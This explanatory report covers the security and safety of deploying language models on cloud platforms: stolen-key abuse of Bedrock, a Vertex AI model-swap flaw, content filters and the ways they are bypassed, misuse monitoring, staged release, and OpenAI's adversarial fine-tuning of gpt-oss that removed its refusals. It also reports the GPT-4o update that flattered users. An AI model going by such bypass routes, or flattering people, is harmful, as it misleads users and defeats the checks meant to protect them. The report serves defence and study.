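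The attacker then checked whether the account recorded its calls to Bedrock models, found that it didn't, and used nine models, including Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Later, the attacker started a GPU machine that cost $32.77 an hour but shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark think the attacker used a language model throughout, partly because some of the scripts referred to a code repository that doesn't exist.

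The stolen keys were permanent. AWS can instead give a program temporary credentials through a role, and these expire automatically. Brucato and Clark recommend using temporary credentials, setting rules that allow only approved models, and logging every model call. A deployer whose application runs in users' browsers should also keep the key on a server, because visitors can read anything the browser receives.

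Thieves usually test a key before using it, which gives the victim a chance to notice. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examined tools that sort stolen AWS keys by whether they work on Bedrock. The tools first look up whose key it is (`GetCallerIdentity`). Some then list the available models (`ListFoundationModels`). Finally, the tools send a short prompt through `InvokeModel` or `Converse`, sometimes in several regions. An application that runs one fine-tuned model has little reason to list models or call them in a region where it isn't deployed, so an alert on either should produce few false alarms.

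### Flaws in shared platforms

Customers of a managed platform depend on it to keep them isolated from one another. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Vertex AI that let an attacker break this isolation without any access to the victim's account. Google's Python library for Vertex AI copies a customer's model to cloud storage, where Google's service reads it. If the customer hadn't chosen a storage location, the library generated the location's name from the customer's project name and region. It didn't check who owned that location, so an attacker could create it in advance and receive the victim's model. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program replaced the model with a malicious pickle file within 1.5 seconds, about a second before Google's service read it.

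When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and obtained a Google access token. The token let the researchers read the files of other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of weights. Unit 42 had reported in 2024 that one poisoned model on Vertex AI could expose a project's other fine-tuned models.

Unit 42 reported the newer flaw on 5 March 2026. Google released a first fix after 26 days and a second after 41. The fixes were in a library that customers install on their own computers, so those with an old copy had to update to version 1.148.0 or later themselves. Naming the storage location explicitly also prevents the attack.

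Prompt reuse can also leak information between customers, because a faster answer suggests that someone else has recently sent the same text. Hou and colleagues cite research in which an attacker used these timing differences to reconstruct other people's prompts. A platform can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, though this makes some responses slower.

Model weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reviews attacks that copy them through the connections between machines or by attaching equipment to the server. Confidential computing, which shields a program from the cloud company that hosts it, adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times and still leaves GPU memory unencrypted. The paper's system scatters the weights so that they are hard to reassemble from a raw copy of memory. These attacks require unusual access, such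 as control of a neighbouring machine's drivers, so they should worry a laboratory with a valuable private model more than a company with a fine-tuned Qwen.

### Flaws in inference engines

Inference engines have security holes like any other software, and a server that requires no login exposes them to anyone who can reach it. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory with three requests. The memory could contain keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama released a fix on 25 February 2026, and the company that found the flaw announced it 69 days later, on 5 May. Operators who updated every month were protected weeks before those who waited for security news. NewMaxx also advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updates, because the updater had an unpatched flaw.

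Many operators take much longer to update. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers. About 1,000 of them ran versions with a flaw that gives an attacker full control, and a ready-made tool exists to exploit it. In Marr's sample of another AI tool, more than 90 per cent of installations had serious known flaws.

### Are managed platforms safer?

Managed platforms deal with the two problems that appear most often in these surveys. Foundry, Modal and Hugging Face require a login by default, and Microsoft patches Foundry's engines. A deployer with nobody to install updates is probably safer on a managed platform.

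The counts of open servers exaggerate the difference, though. The surveys searched for software that people install themselves, so they would mostly miss a managed endpoint that someone had made public, and they don't show how many self-hosted servers are properly closed. Renting from a large cloud company doesn't secure a server by itself, since 32 per cent of the servers in SentinelLABS's count were on the largest clouds.

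Managed platforms also have their own risks. A single flaw in a catalogue or client library can affect many customers, and a stolen cloud key is more valuable to an attacker than access to one GPU. A team that runs its own server on a private network and updates it monthly avoids these risks and may be just as safe. On either kind of host, the deployer has to check where the model files came from and protect the keys.

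### Before launch

| Check | How a failure shows in logs or bills |
|---|---|
| All files match the hashes of the tested copy, and the weights are in safetensors | The container contacts unknown addresses at start-up, or the answers change without an update |
| The script fixes the model's revision, and the owner's account still exists | The download log shows a redirect (code 307) or "not found" (404) |
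| A request without a token fails | Unknown addresses ask for the model list, or an idle endpoint never scales to zero |
| The key works only for this endpoint and expires | The log shows `ListFoundationModels` or calls from new regions, or the bill includes models nobody uses |
| Logging of model calls is on | The bill rises with no matching requests in the log, or someone has checked or changed the logging settings |
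| The maximum number of replicas and a spending alert are set | Replicas stay at the maximum overnight, or the daily cost jumps |
| The engine and the platform's client library are current | The start-up log lists a version older than the latest security fix |
| Model uploads go to storage the deployer owns | The upload log names a location that isn't in the deployer's account |

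## Content filters and misuse monitoring on hosted models

Anyone with a valid key, even a stolen one, can send a model any prompt, so platforms limit the harm in two ways. A content filter checks each prompt and answer separately and can block it immediately. Misuse monitoring examines a customer's traffic over days or weeks, and the platform can question or suspend the customer. Deployers who fine-tune an open-weight model often get little of either protection unless they set it up themselves.

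### How a filter decides

On Foundry, the filter for OpenAI models works in four steps:

1. Classifiers rate the prompt as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another classifier looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules.
2. If a rating reaches the threshold, the application receives an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`.
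3. Otherwise the model answers, and classifiers rate the answer too. They also look for copyrighted text and code.
4. If the answer reaches the threshold, the reply carries `content_filter` as the reason it ended.

The default threshold is medium, so Foundry blocks content rated medium or high and allows content rated safe or low. In Microsoft's examples for violence, "You are the bomb!" is rated safe, a claim that physical punishment does children no harm is rated low, and advice to kill a stranger in another city is rated medium.

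Its example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets this message through. If the deployer of a counselling assistant lowered the threshold as a precaution, this person would get an error message instead of an answer.

Amazon's filter for Bedrock, called Guardrails, uses a different scale. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it rates how confident the classifier is that a text is harmful, while Foundry rates how severe the harm is. A mild insult that is plainly an insult could therefore pass on Foundry but be blocked on Bedrock. The names of the settings also run in opposite directions:

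| Setting | Foundry blocks | Bedrock blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High confidence only |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high confidence |
| High | High severity only | Low, medium and high confidence |

A deployer who moves from Bedrock to Foundry and keeps the filter set to High goes from the strictest setting to the loosest one short of no filter. Microsoft's guide to guardrails (the company's name for bundles of filter settings) confusingly labels Low "least restrictive", although it defines Low as the setting that flags the most.

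Microsoft trained and tested the four severity classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They may work in other languages, but someone deploying a Southeast Asian model such as SEA-LION would have to test that. Like Microsoft's fine-tuning checks, the default filter has no category for hacking, so only the model's own refusal can block a request for malware.

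### Missed harm and blocked work

A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The error rates in this table are invented for the example, and a deployer would have to measure the real ones.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 70% | 95% |
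| Legitimate requests blocked | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 30 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | 100 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 41% | 4.5% |

The strict threshold blocks 25 more harmful requests a day, but also about 1,900 more legitimate ones, or 76 for each harmful one. That trade-off is poor for a recipe assistant but may be acceptable for a service that teenagers use to ask about medicines. If harmful requests were ten times as common, the strict threshold would block between seven and eight more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. An anonymous public chatbot can therefore warrant a stricter setting than a tool for staff.

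Deployers can estimate both error rates before launch. Bedrock's `ApplyGuardrail` operation runs the filter on any text without calling a model, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Deployers can use it to test the harmful and harmless prompts from the acceptance test, along with 1,000 ordinary requests, at each setting.

A filter can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 can pass suspicious questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. At 100,000 sessions a day, that could be thousands of sessions, but users whose harmless questions are flagged still get an answer.

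Changing the threshold doesn't fix every filter error. In April, a customer complained on Microsoft Q&A (2026) that Foundry was blocking harmless prompts even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest setting. The same model apparently behaved differently in another region. This is only one complaint, but it is a reason to repeat the filter test after moving a deployment to another region.

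### The same model with and without a filter

In Microsoft's older Foundry portal, now called "classic", serverless deployments filter text at medium severity by default, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Deployers can switch the filter off when they create the deployment or later. The filter also doesn't run if the application calls the model through any interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, so a developer who switches to another client library could lose it without changing a safety setting. For two Llama 3.2 models that accept images, Microsoft filters the text but not the images.

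In the new portal, models get a guardrail called `Microsoft.DefaultV2`. Customers can change its thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn off a category for models that Microsoft sells itself. It is less clear whether the filtering covers Claude, which Microsoft lists as a partner's model. According to the guardrails guide, the system covers only models sold by Azure, but Microsoft's deployment overview lists built-in filtering for all standard deployments, which include Claude.

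A Llama model on Foundry can be filtered or unfiltered depending on its deployment type, because Managed Compute had no built-in filter during its preview.

On Bedrock, the deployer has to create a guardrail and name it in each request. If a request leaves it out, the model answers without a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* lists Guardrails among the tools that work with imported models. Guardrails work only on the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint, not the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, and some models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, don't support them.

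Since April 2026, a company can impose a guardrail on all its AWS accounts from one place. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes this as covering all model calls on Bedrock. That seems to conflict with the lack of guardrail support on the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, so a company that relies on the rule should test that endpoint or block access to it. Microsoft similarly lets administrators set minimum guardrails for a whole subscription.

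Google now leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Gemini's protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, are always on, according to Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*. Model Armor, a separate Google Cloud service, can also screen traffic to other models, including those that run on vLLM.

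| Route | On by default | Can the deployer remove it? | Covers custom models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry classic, serverless | Yes, at medium | Yes, with a toggle or by using another API | No, these use Managed Compute |
| New Foundry, models Microsoft sells | Yes, at medium | Only with Microsoft's approval | Fine-tuned versions of these models |
| Foundry Managed Compute (preview) | No | Nothing to remove | Only if the application calls a filter |
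| Amazon Bedrock | No | Yes, by leaving it out, unless the company enforces it | Yes, including imported models, on `bedrock-runtime` |
| Google, Gemini models | Core protections only | Not the core protections | Other models need Model Armor |
| Engine on a rented GPU | No | Nothing to remove | Only if the deployer adds a filter |

A deployer can check a filter by sending one request through the live application. The prompt should be something the model would answer but the filter would block, such as a request to translate a violent threat from a novel. On Foundry, a working filter returns the `content_filter` code. A polite refusal probably came from the model, so it doesn't show that the filter works.

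### Adding a filter to a fine-tuned model

On Managed Compute or a rented GPU, the deployer's application sends the prompt to a safety service, reads the ratings, decides whether to call the model, and then sends the model's answer for a second check. Microsoft's Content Safety service and Bedrock's `ApplyGuardrail` both work this way, and the model can run on a different cloud. When an application calls Model Armor directly, the service only reports problems, and the application must block the content itself.

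This arrangement protects the application but not the endpoint, because anyone with the endpoint's key can call the model directly and skip the filter. Putting the filter in a small gateway prevents this if the gateway is the only program with the key.

If an application streams its answers word by word, a check on the finished answer comes too late. The application can hold back each paragraph until the filter has rated it, but users then wait longer for the first word. The deployer also has to decide what the application does when the safety service is down. If it keeps answering, it has no filter during the outage, and users won't notice.

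Agents, which are models that can use other programs, need more checks. On Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in user messages and final answers, so Foundry doesn't check for it in what the agent sends to its tools or what they send back. If a deployer tested the model's filter before building the agent, those results don't apply to the agent.

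### Looking for patterns

A single blocked request is weak evidence of misuse. In the example with the strict threshold, fewer than one in 20 blocked requests was harmful. Several blocks from the same person are much stronger evidence. Suppose the 100,000 requests come from 5,000 people who send 20 each. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance that a harmless user has five or more requests blocked in a day is about 1 in 26,000, so the service would see one false alarm of this kind about every five days. Someone who rephrases a harmful request 20 times would have about 19 blocked.

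Real errors aren't independent, so a crime novelist might trigger false alarms every day. But the calculation shows why platforms want to look at more than one request at a time, which requires keeping some record of earlier ones.

Until recently, AWS monitored Bedrock for misuse with a fully automated system, according to the April 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Classifiers rated prompts and answers, sometimes including those of models fine-tuned on Bedrock, and AWS looked for recurring violations in the ratings. No text was stored or read by a person, but AWS could share anonymised ratings with the companies that made the models.

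By October, AWS had replaced this with rules that vary by model. This table shows what AWS keeps for abuse detection, according to the later version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention*.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b | Exempt from OpenAI's retention rule |
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days |
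| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days; AWS staff may read flagged traffic |

### The base developer sets the terms

The same customer on the same platform can thus be monitored closely on one model and hardly at all on another, mostly because base model developers set different requirements. AWS says some developers require human review as a condition of access, and it built its data retention settings around that. A customer chooses the most retention it will accept, from none to retention with human review by AWS, and each model has a minimum. A customer who has chosen none gets an error when calling Fable 5. Choosing human review doesn't make AWS retain anything from Opus 4.8, because that model doesn't require it.

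Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. The policies "follow the model" to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so customers can't avoid them by switching clouds. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November, the day it designated the model.

Google Cloud's logging rules also vary by model. It keeps prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days, and customers can ask to opt out. They may not be able to opt out for models Google calls "Advanced AI", which include some from Anthropic, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Prompt logging is off by default for partners' models and open models that customers pay for by the token.

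The platform still makes some decisions. AWS checks images for child sexual abuse material with every model, and can report it to the authorities. If a customer lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS also stores the retained text in the region that handled the request, which may not be the one the customer chose.

It is practical to exempt open-weight models from monitoring because someone whom AWS cut off from gpt-oss-120b could download it and run it elsewhere, so monitoring it on one cloud would achieve less than monitoring a closed model. But the exemption means that the models whose safeguards anyone can remove by fine-tuning are monitored the least. For most of them, the deployer is the only party with both the means and a reason to look for misuse.

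### The privacy objection

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to a setting called `provider_data_share`. AWS would then send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff read them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed with AWS.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described the objections. Companies would have to add Anthropic to their list of data processors, amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use. US hospitals need a signed agreement with any company that handles patient data on their behalf, and many had one only with AWS. European companies worried that US authorities could demand the stored text under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad.

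Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up the main reason to use Bedrock, its position as a neutral party between customers and model makers. Farris also objected that the new setting became available at the same time as the models, so security teams had no time to prepare. AWS logged changes to the setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms would have missed an employee switching it on.

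Anthropic's main reply is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse split into many small tasks across sessions and accounts, and attackers who use a legitimate customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic says it needs to store traffic for a while to connect these requests, and that it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. The argument about patterns is sound, as the example with repeated blocks shows. But the announcement doesn't report how many attacks Anthropic found by storing traffic for 30 days, so customers can't weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

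AWS has since taken over the reviewing, so the retained text stays in its systems and its own staff do any reading. The old setting still exists but no longer sends anything to Anthropic. This resolves much of Farris's complaint about neutrality, but it does little for a law firm that can't let outsiders read clients' documents, because AWS's staff are outsiders too.

Anthropic's second reply, announced with Fable 5.1, goes further by letting customers store the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Under this scheme, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the traffic and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar scheme in August. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented the change as a retreat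 after customers pushed back.

The scheme suits a bank whose employee has lost a key, because the bank wants to know. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, since the warning goes to the attacker. This makes it more important to know who the customer is, as a later section discusses. Logs stored with Amazon or Microsoft are also held by an American company, though encryption keys that only the customer holds should make them harder to hand over.

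Anthropic is introducing the scheme in phases. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. On Bedrock, this option for Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic has accepted that it can't connect these customers' sessions for a few months, probably because it considers large, regulated companies a small risk. A clinic that isn't eligible can use Opus 4.8, which AWS runs without keeping anything, or host an open-weight model.

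### Monitoring your own deployment

A deployer who hosts an open-weight model has to decide what to log. A useful record of each request contains a user number that doesn't reveal the person's name, the filter's ratings and whether the filter blocked the request. With these records, the deployer can count blocks per user without keeping every conversation. It can store the full text of flagged requests only, perhaps for 30 days and accessible to one or two people. A hospital's log of blocked prompts is still patient data, so the objections to Anthropic's policy also apply to the hospital's own records.

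Deployers may also hear about misuse from the platform. AWS emails the address on the account and, according to *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, asks the deployer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours, then investigate and explain what they changed. The report includes a small sample of prompt identifiers. Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a deployer who never turned it on may be unable to find the prompts or the user who sent them. If the address belongs to someone who has left the company and nobody replies, AWS can suspend access, and the deployer may first learn of the problem when the application stops working.

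## Deciding on release when deployment takes minutes

Monitoring catches misuse after a service has opened. Before opening one, teams used to need weeks to set up their own servers, which gave the security, legal and finance departments, and the people who would have to answer complaints, time to hear about the project and object. Nobody designed this delay as a safety check, and it held up good projects as long as bad ones. But when a platform does the setup in ten minutes, that time to object is lost.

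### Staged release

Developers of base models have sometimes deliberately delayed release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others by email. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months.

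| 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In the meantime, OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger versions. Cornell studied how easily the model's text deceived people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with it. OpenAI's own staff watched public online forums and found people talking about misuse, mostly without the skills to carry it out, but no direct misuse. They could not rule out misuse by states or organised criminals, who are harder to observe.

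Delaying GPT-2's release could work only until someone else built the same model. Students at two universities replicated it within months. One student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, while another group released a similar model. The lack of visible misuse could mean either that the delay helped or that the fears were exaggerated.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes using the delays in a staged release for independent audits. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

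*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places staged release on a scale of six levels of access. The scale describes the choices of base model developers, but someone who fine-tunes a model has the same choices.

| Level | Example for a fine-tuned model | Can the deployer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only the team that trained it can use it | Nobody else has it |
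| Gradual or staged | One department uses it first, then the whole company | Yes, at each stage |
| Hosted | Visitors use it through a chat page | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Other companies' programs call the endpoint | Yes, but those programs stop working |
| Downloadable | Anyone can copy the adapter from Hugging Face | No |
| Fully open | Anyone can copy the adapter, the training data and the code | No |

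A release stage can end earlier than planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Deployment before anyone has seen the model

For OpenAI models, Microsoft offers an option "to save time" that deploys a fine-tuned model as soon as training succeeds. The customer selects it before training starts, when there is no fine-tuned model to test. Training takes minutes to hours, and if it ends at night, the endpoint may be running before anyone at the company has read any of the model's answers.

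*Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* (davevoutila, 2025) sensibly recommended the option to customers who wanted to evaluate the model straight after training. They can choose a Developer deployment for this, but if they choose Global Standard, the option creates a production endpoint.

A new production endpoint has no users at first. The deployment gets its own name, and the company's application keeps calling the old one until someone changes the name in its settings. That change is the release, so it should require approval. Programs that already hold the account's key can still call the new deployment without that approval.

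### Putting a pause back

A company can prevent the person who trains a model from also releasing it. On Foundry, someone with the Foundry User role can train but not deploy. However, Microsoft's fine-tuning guide lists the Foundry Owner role as a prerequisite, and an Owner can do both. A company can instead make the trainer a Foundry User and the approver a Foundry Account Owner, who can deploy models but not build in projects.

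This separation has gaps. According to Microsoft, Account Owners can assign themselves the Foundry User role, and Azure's general Contributor role can also deploy models. Roles restrict only people who sign in with their own identity, so anyone with an account key has full access. Microsoft's sample custom role for agent builders includes permission to read the keys, so a company that copies it may undo part of the separation.

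Shukla (2025), in guidance for Microsoft's customers, recommends that nobody have standing permission to change a production system. An automated pipeline makes the changes, and people get temporary access in exceptional cases. The pipeline can also block the deployment of a model that has no test results on file.

Microsoft's Developer deployments are for testing and expire after 24 hours, whether or not anyone uses them. Microsoft then removes the deployment but keeps the model, which the customer can deploy again. A forgotten test therefore doesn't keep running, as it would on an ordinary endpoint. A day is long enough to run the acceptance test, and people can read the saved answers afterwards. The tier doesn't guarantee where data is stored, so a European clinic shouldn't use real patients' messages in the test. It also covers only certain OpenAI models. For an open-weight model, a scheduled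 script can delete the endpoint instead.

The application can first send a small share of users to the new version and the rest to the old one. It should keep each user on one version so that nobody switches in the middle of a conversation. If a service receives 2,000 requests a day and the new version gives a harmful answer to one in 500, sending it all the traffic would produce about 28 harmful answers between weekly readings of the logs.

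| Share of traffic on the new version | Harmful answers in the first week | Chance that the logs contain at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 25% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 28 | Almost certain |

A 5 per cent share prevents about 27 harmful answers that week, but the reader has a one in four chance of finding nothing and approving a faulty model. Two weeks at 5 per cent would reduce that chance to about 6 per cent. If nobody reads the logs, a small share only postpones the harm.

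**A tested rollback.** The quickest way to roll back is to keep the old deployment running and change the deployment name in the application's settings. Keeping an old version on a DigitalOcean H100 for two weeks costs about $1,480. Storing the model without running it is much cheaper, and Microsoft stores fine-tuned OpenAI models for free, but the deployer then has to wait for a new deployment, and the region may have no spare GPUs.

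Foundry also keeps the last three checkpoints of each training job. These are versions of the new model from different points in training, so they can't be used to restore the model that was in service before, and each one needs its own safety test. A rollback must also restore the old system prompt, because Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may perform worse with a prompt other than the one used in training. The deployer should time one rollback before launch.

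### When the base developer publishes weights

A deployer can close an endpoint with one delete request, but a base developer who publishes weights cannot shut the model down this way, and other companies may offer it within days.

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft added it to its catalogue nine days later, according to *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Microsoft, 2025). Customers who clicked "deploy" would have an address and a key "in less than a minute". Foley (2025) reports in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that Microsoft cited automated attacks on the model, content filtering and security scans as safeguards. Unless Microsoft had early access, it did all this testing in those nine days.

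Hosts were faster with Kimi K3 in 2026. Moonshot released the model on 17 July and published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). vLLM supported it the same day, and Fireworks AI, Together AI, Modal, Baseten and DigitalOcean soon announced hosting for it, according to 字母榜's Chinese technology commentary *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). By 30 July customers could use it on Foundry through Fireworks (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*). Amazon Bedrock added it on 21 September under a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Support on the first day suggests that some engineers had the technical details in advance, but outside researchers could not yet have tested the weights for long.

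Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, which also depends on hardware, skills and cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录*. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which would cost about $3,700 a day at DigitalOcean's price. Most people can therefore use the model only through a host, and would lose access if the hosts removed it. Removal would not stop a well-funded group that had already downloaded the weights. Removing a model with 8 billion weights would achieve very little, because it runs on a good laptop.

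### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because it could not take the weights back, it first tried to find out what an attacker could turn them into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the test. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on GPU time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then did what this attacker would do:

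1. They trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability.
2. To increase its skill in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist problems, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
3. To increase its hacking skill, they trained it on puzzles from security competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

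On one biology test of open questions about planning an attack, the version that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously trained version scored higher than human experts. Testing only the version meant for publication would have missed this. The maliciously trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI compared the trained model with o3, a closed model it had already rated below "High", the risk level at which it requires stronger safeguards. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, did worse on the others, and did about as well on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the trained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b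 Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On the SecureBio tests, the trained model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The real gap was probably smaller, because Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same malicious training. The weakness of this comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers take turns publishing a model three points better than the best open one, the last model is 27 points better than the first, although each release added little. The test also covered only the training methods of August 2025, and the weights will remain available to people with better methods.

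Few deployers could afford such a test, and most don't need it because users of an endpoint can't retrain the model behind it. A deployer who plans to publish a fine-tuned model should ask whether the new training data adds a dangerous skill that the base model lacked. Notes from a virology laboratory might add such a skill, unlike a clinic's booking conversations.

### Who deploys models, and what they check

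Solaiman and colleagues point out that well-designed interfaces let people without a technical background complete technical tasks, and count this as both a benefit and a risk. How many such people deploy language models, and what they check beforehand, is largely unknown, and there seems to be no survey on it. The platforms could answer much of this from their own records of when training ended, when the first requests arrived and whether the customer ran an evaluation in between, but none appears to have published such figures.

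The indirect evidence is discouraging but limited. Only 5 per cent of the model cards in the audit of public fine-tunes mentioned safety, and tens of thousands of people run Ollama servers that anyone can use. Both figures cover people who publish models or run their own servers, so they are weak evidence about a clinic or a shop that deploys a model on a managed platform. Some makers may also have run safety tests that they didn't mention.

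People without technical training can still be careful. A receptionist knows what patients ask and would recognise a bad answer sooner than an engineer. But non-specialists are less likely to know that a test result applies only to the version tested, or that a supplier can replace that version without telling them.

### Two failures

The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers had designed it to take people through a body-image programme using answers experts had written in advance, and had tested it in a trial. In May 2023, as the association was closing its staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within about a day.

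NPR reported that June that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature in a 2022 upgrade. Cass said that the association's contract covered the change. The association said that Cass had never told it about the change and that it would not have agreed. The trial had tested the scripted version of Tessa, not the version that advised Maxwell. Because the helpline was closing, the association had little to fall back on when it switched Tessa off.

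The second failure was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, after which the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Three days later it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

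OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, which is good practice, but the results were misleading because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Testers had warned OpenAI about the update, and the company has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Is easy deployment the problem?

One view is that harm comes from bad decisions rather than easy tools. Slower access to GPUs would have prevented neither failure. Tessa was the product of years of research and a contract with a specialist supplier, and OpenAI has more engineers than almost any deployer. OpenAI overruled the people who had doubts, and in Tessa's case, by the association's account, nobody asked them.

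The argument is good, but it relies on cases that reached the news, which reports on well-known organisations. If a small clinic's assistant gave four patients bad advice, probably nobody outside the clinic would hear of it. Easier tools also let people do things they could not do before. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues compared a future public service for generating text to the DeepFakes app, which let people without technical skill make fake videos.

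Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, make the most detailed case that easier fine-tuning makes downloadable models more hazardous. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, more small groups with harmful aims can afford to adapt a model. When many people can share the cost of building capable models, there may also be more models than evaluators can test, some from anonymous developers. Chan and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders, but their argument is theoretical, and they accept that better defences could reduce the total harm.

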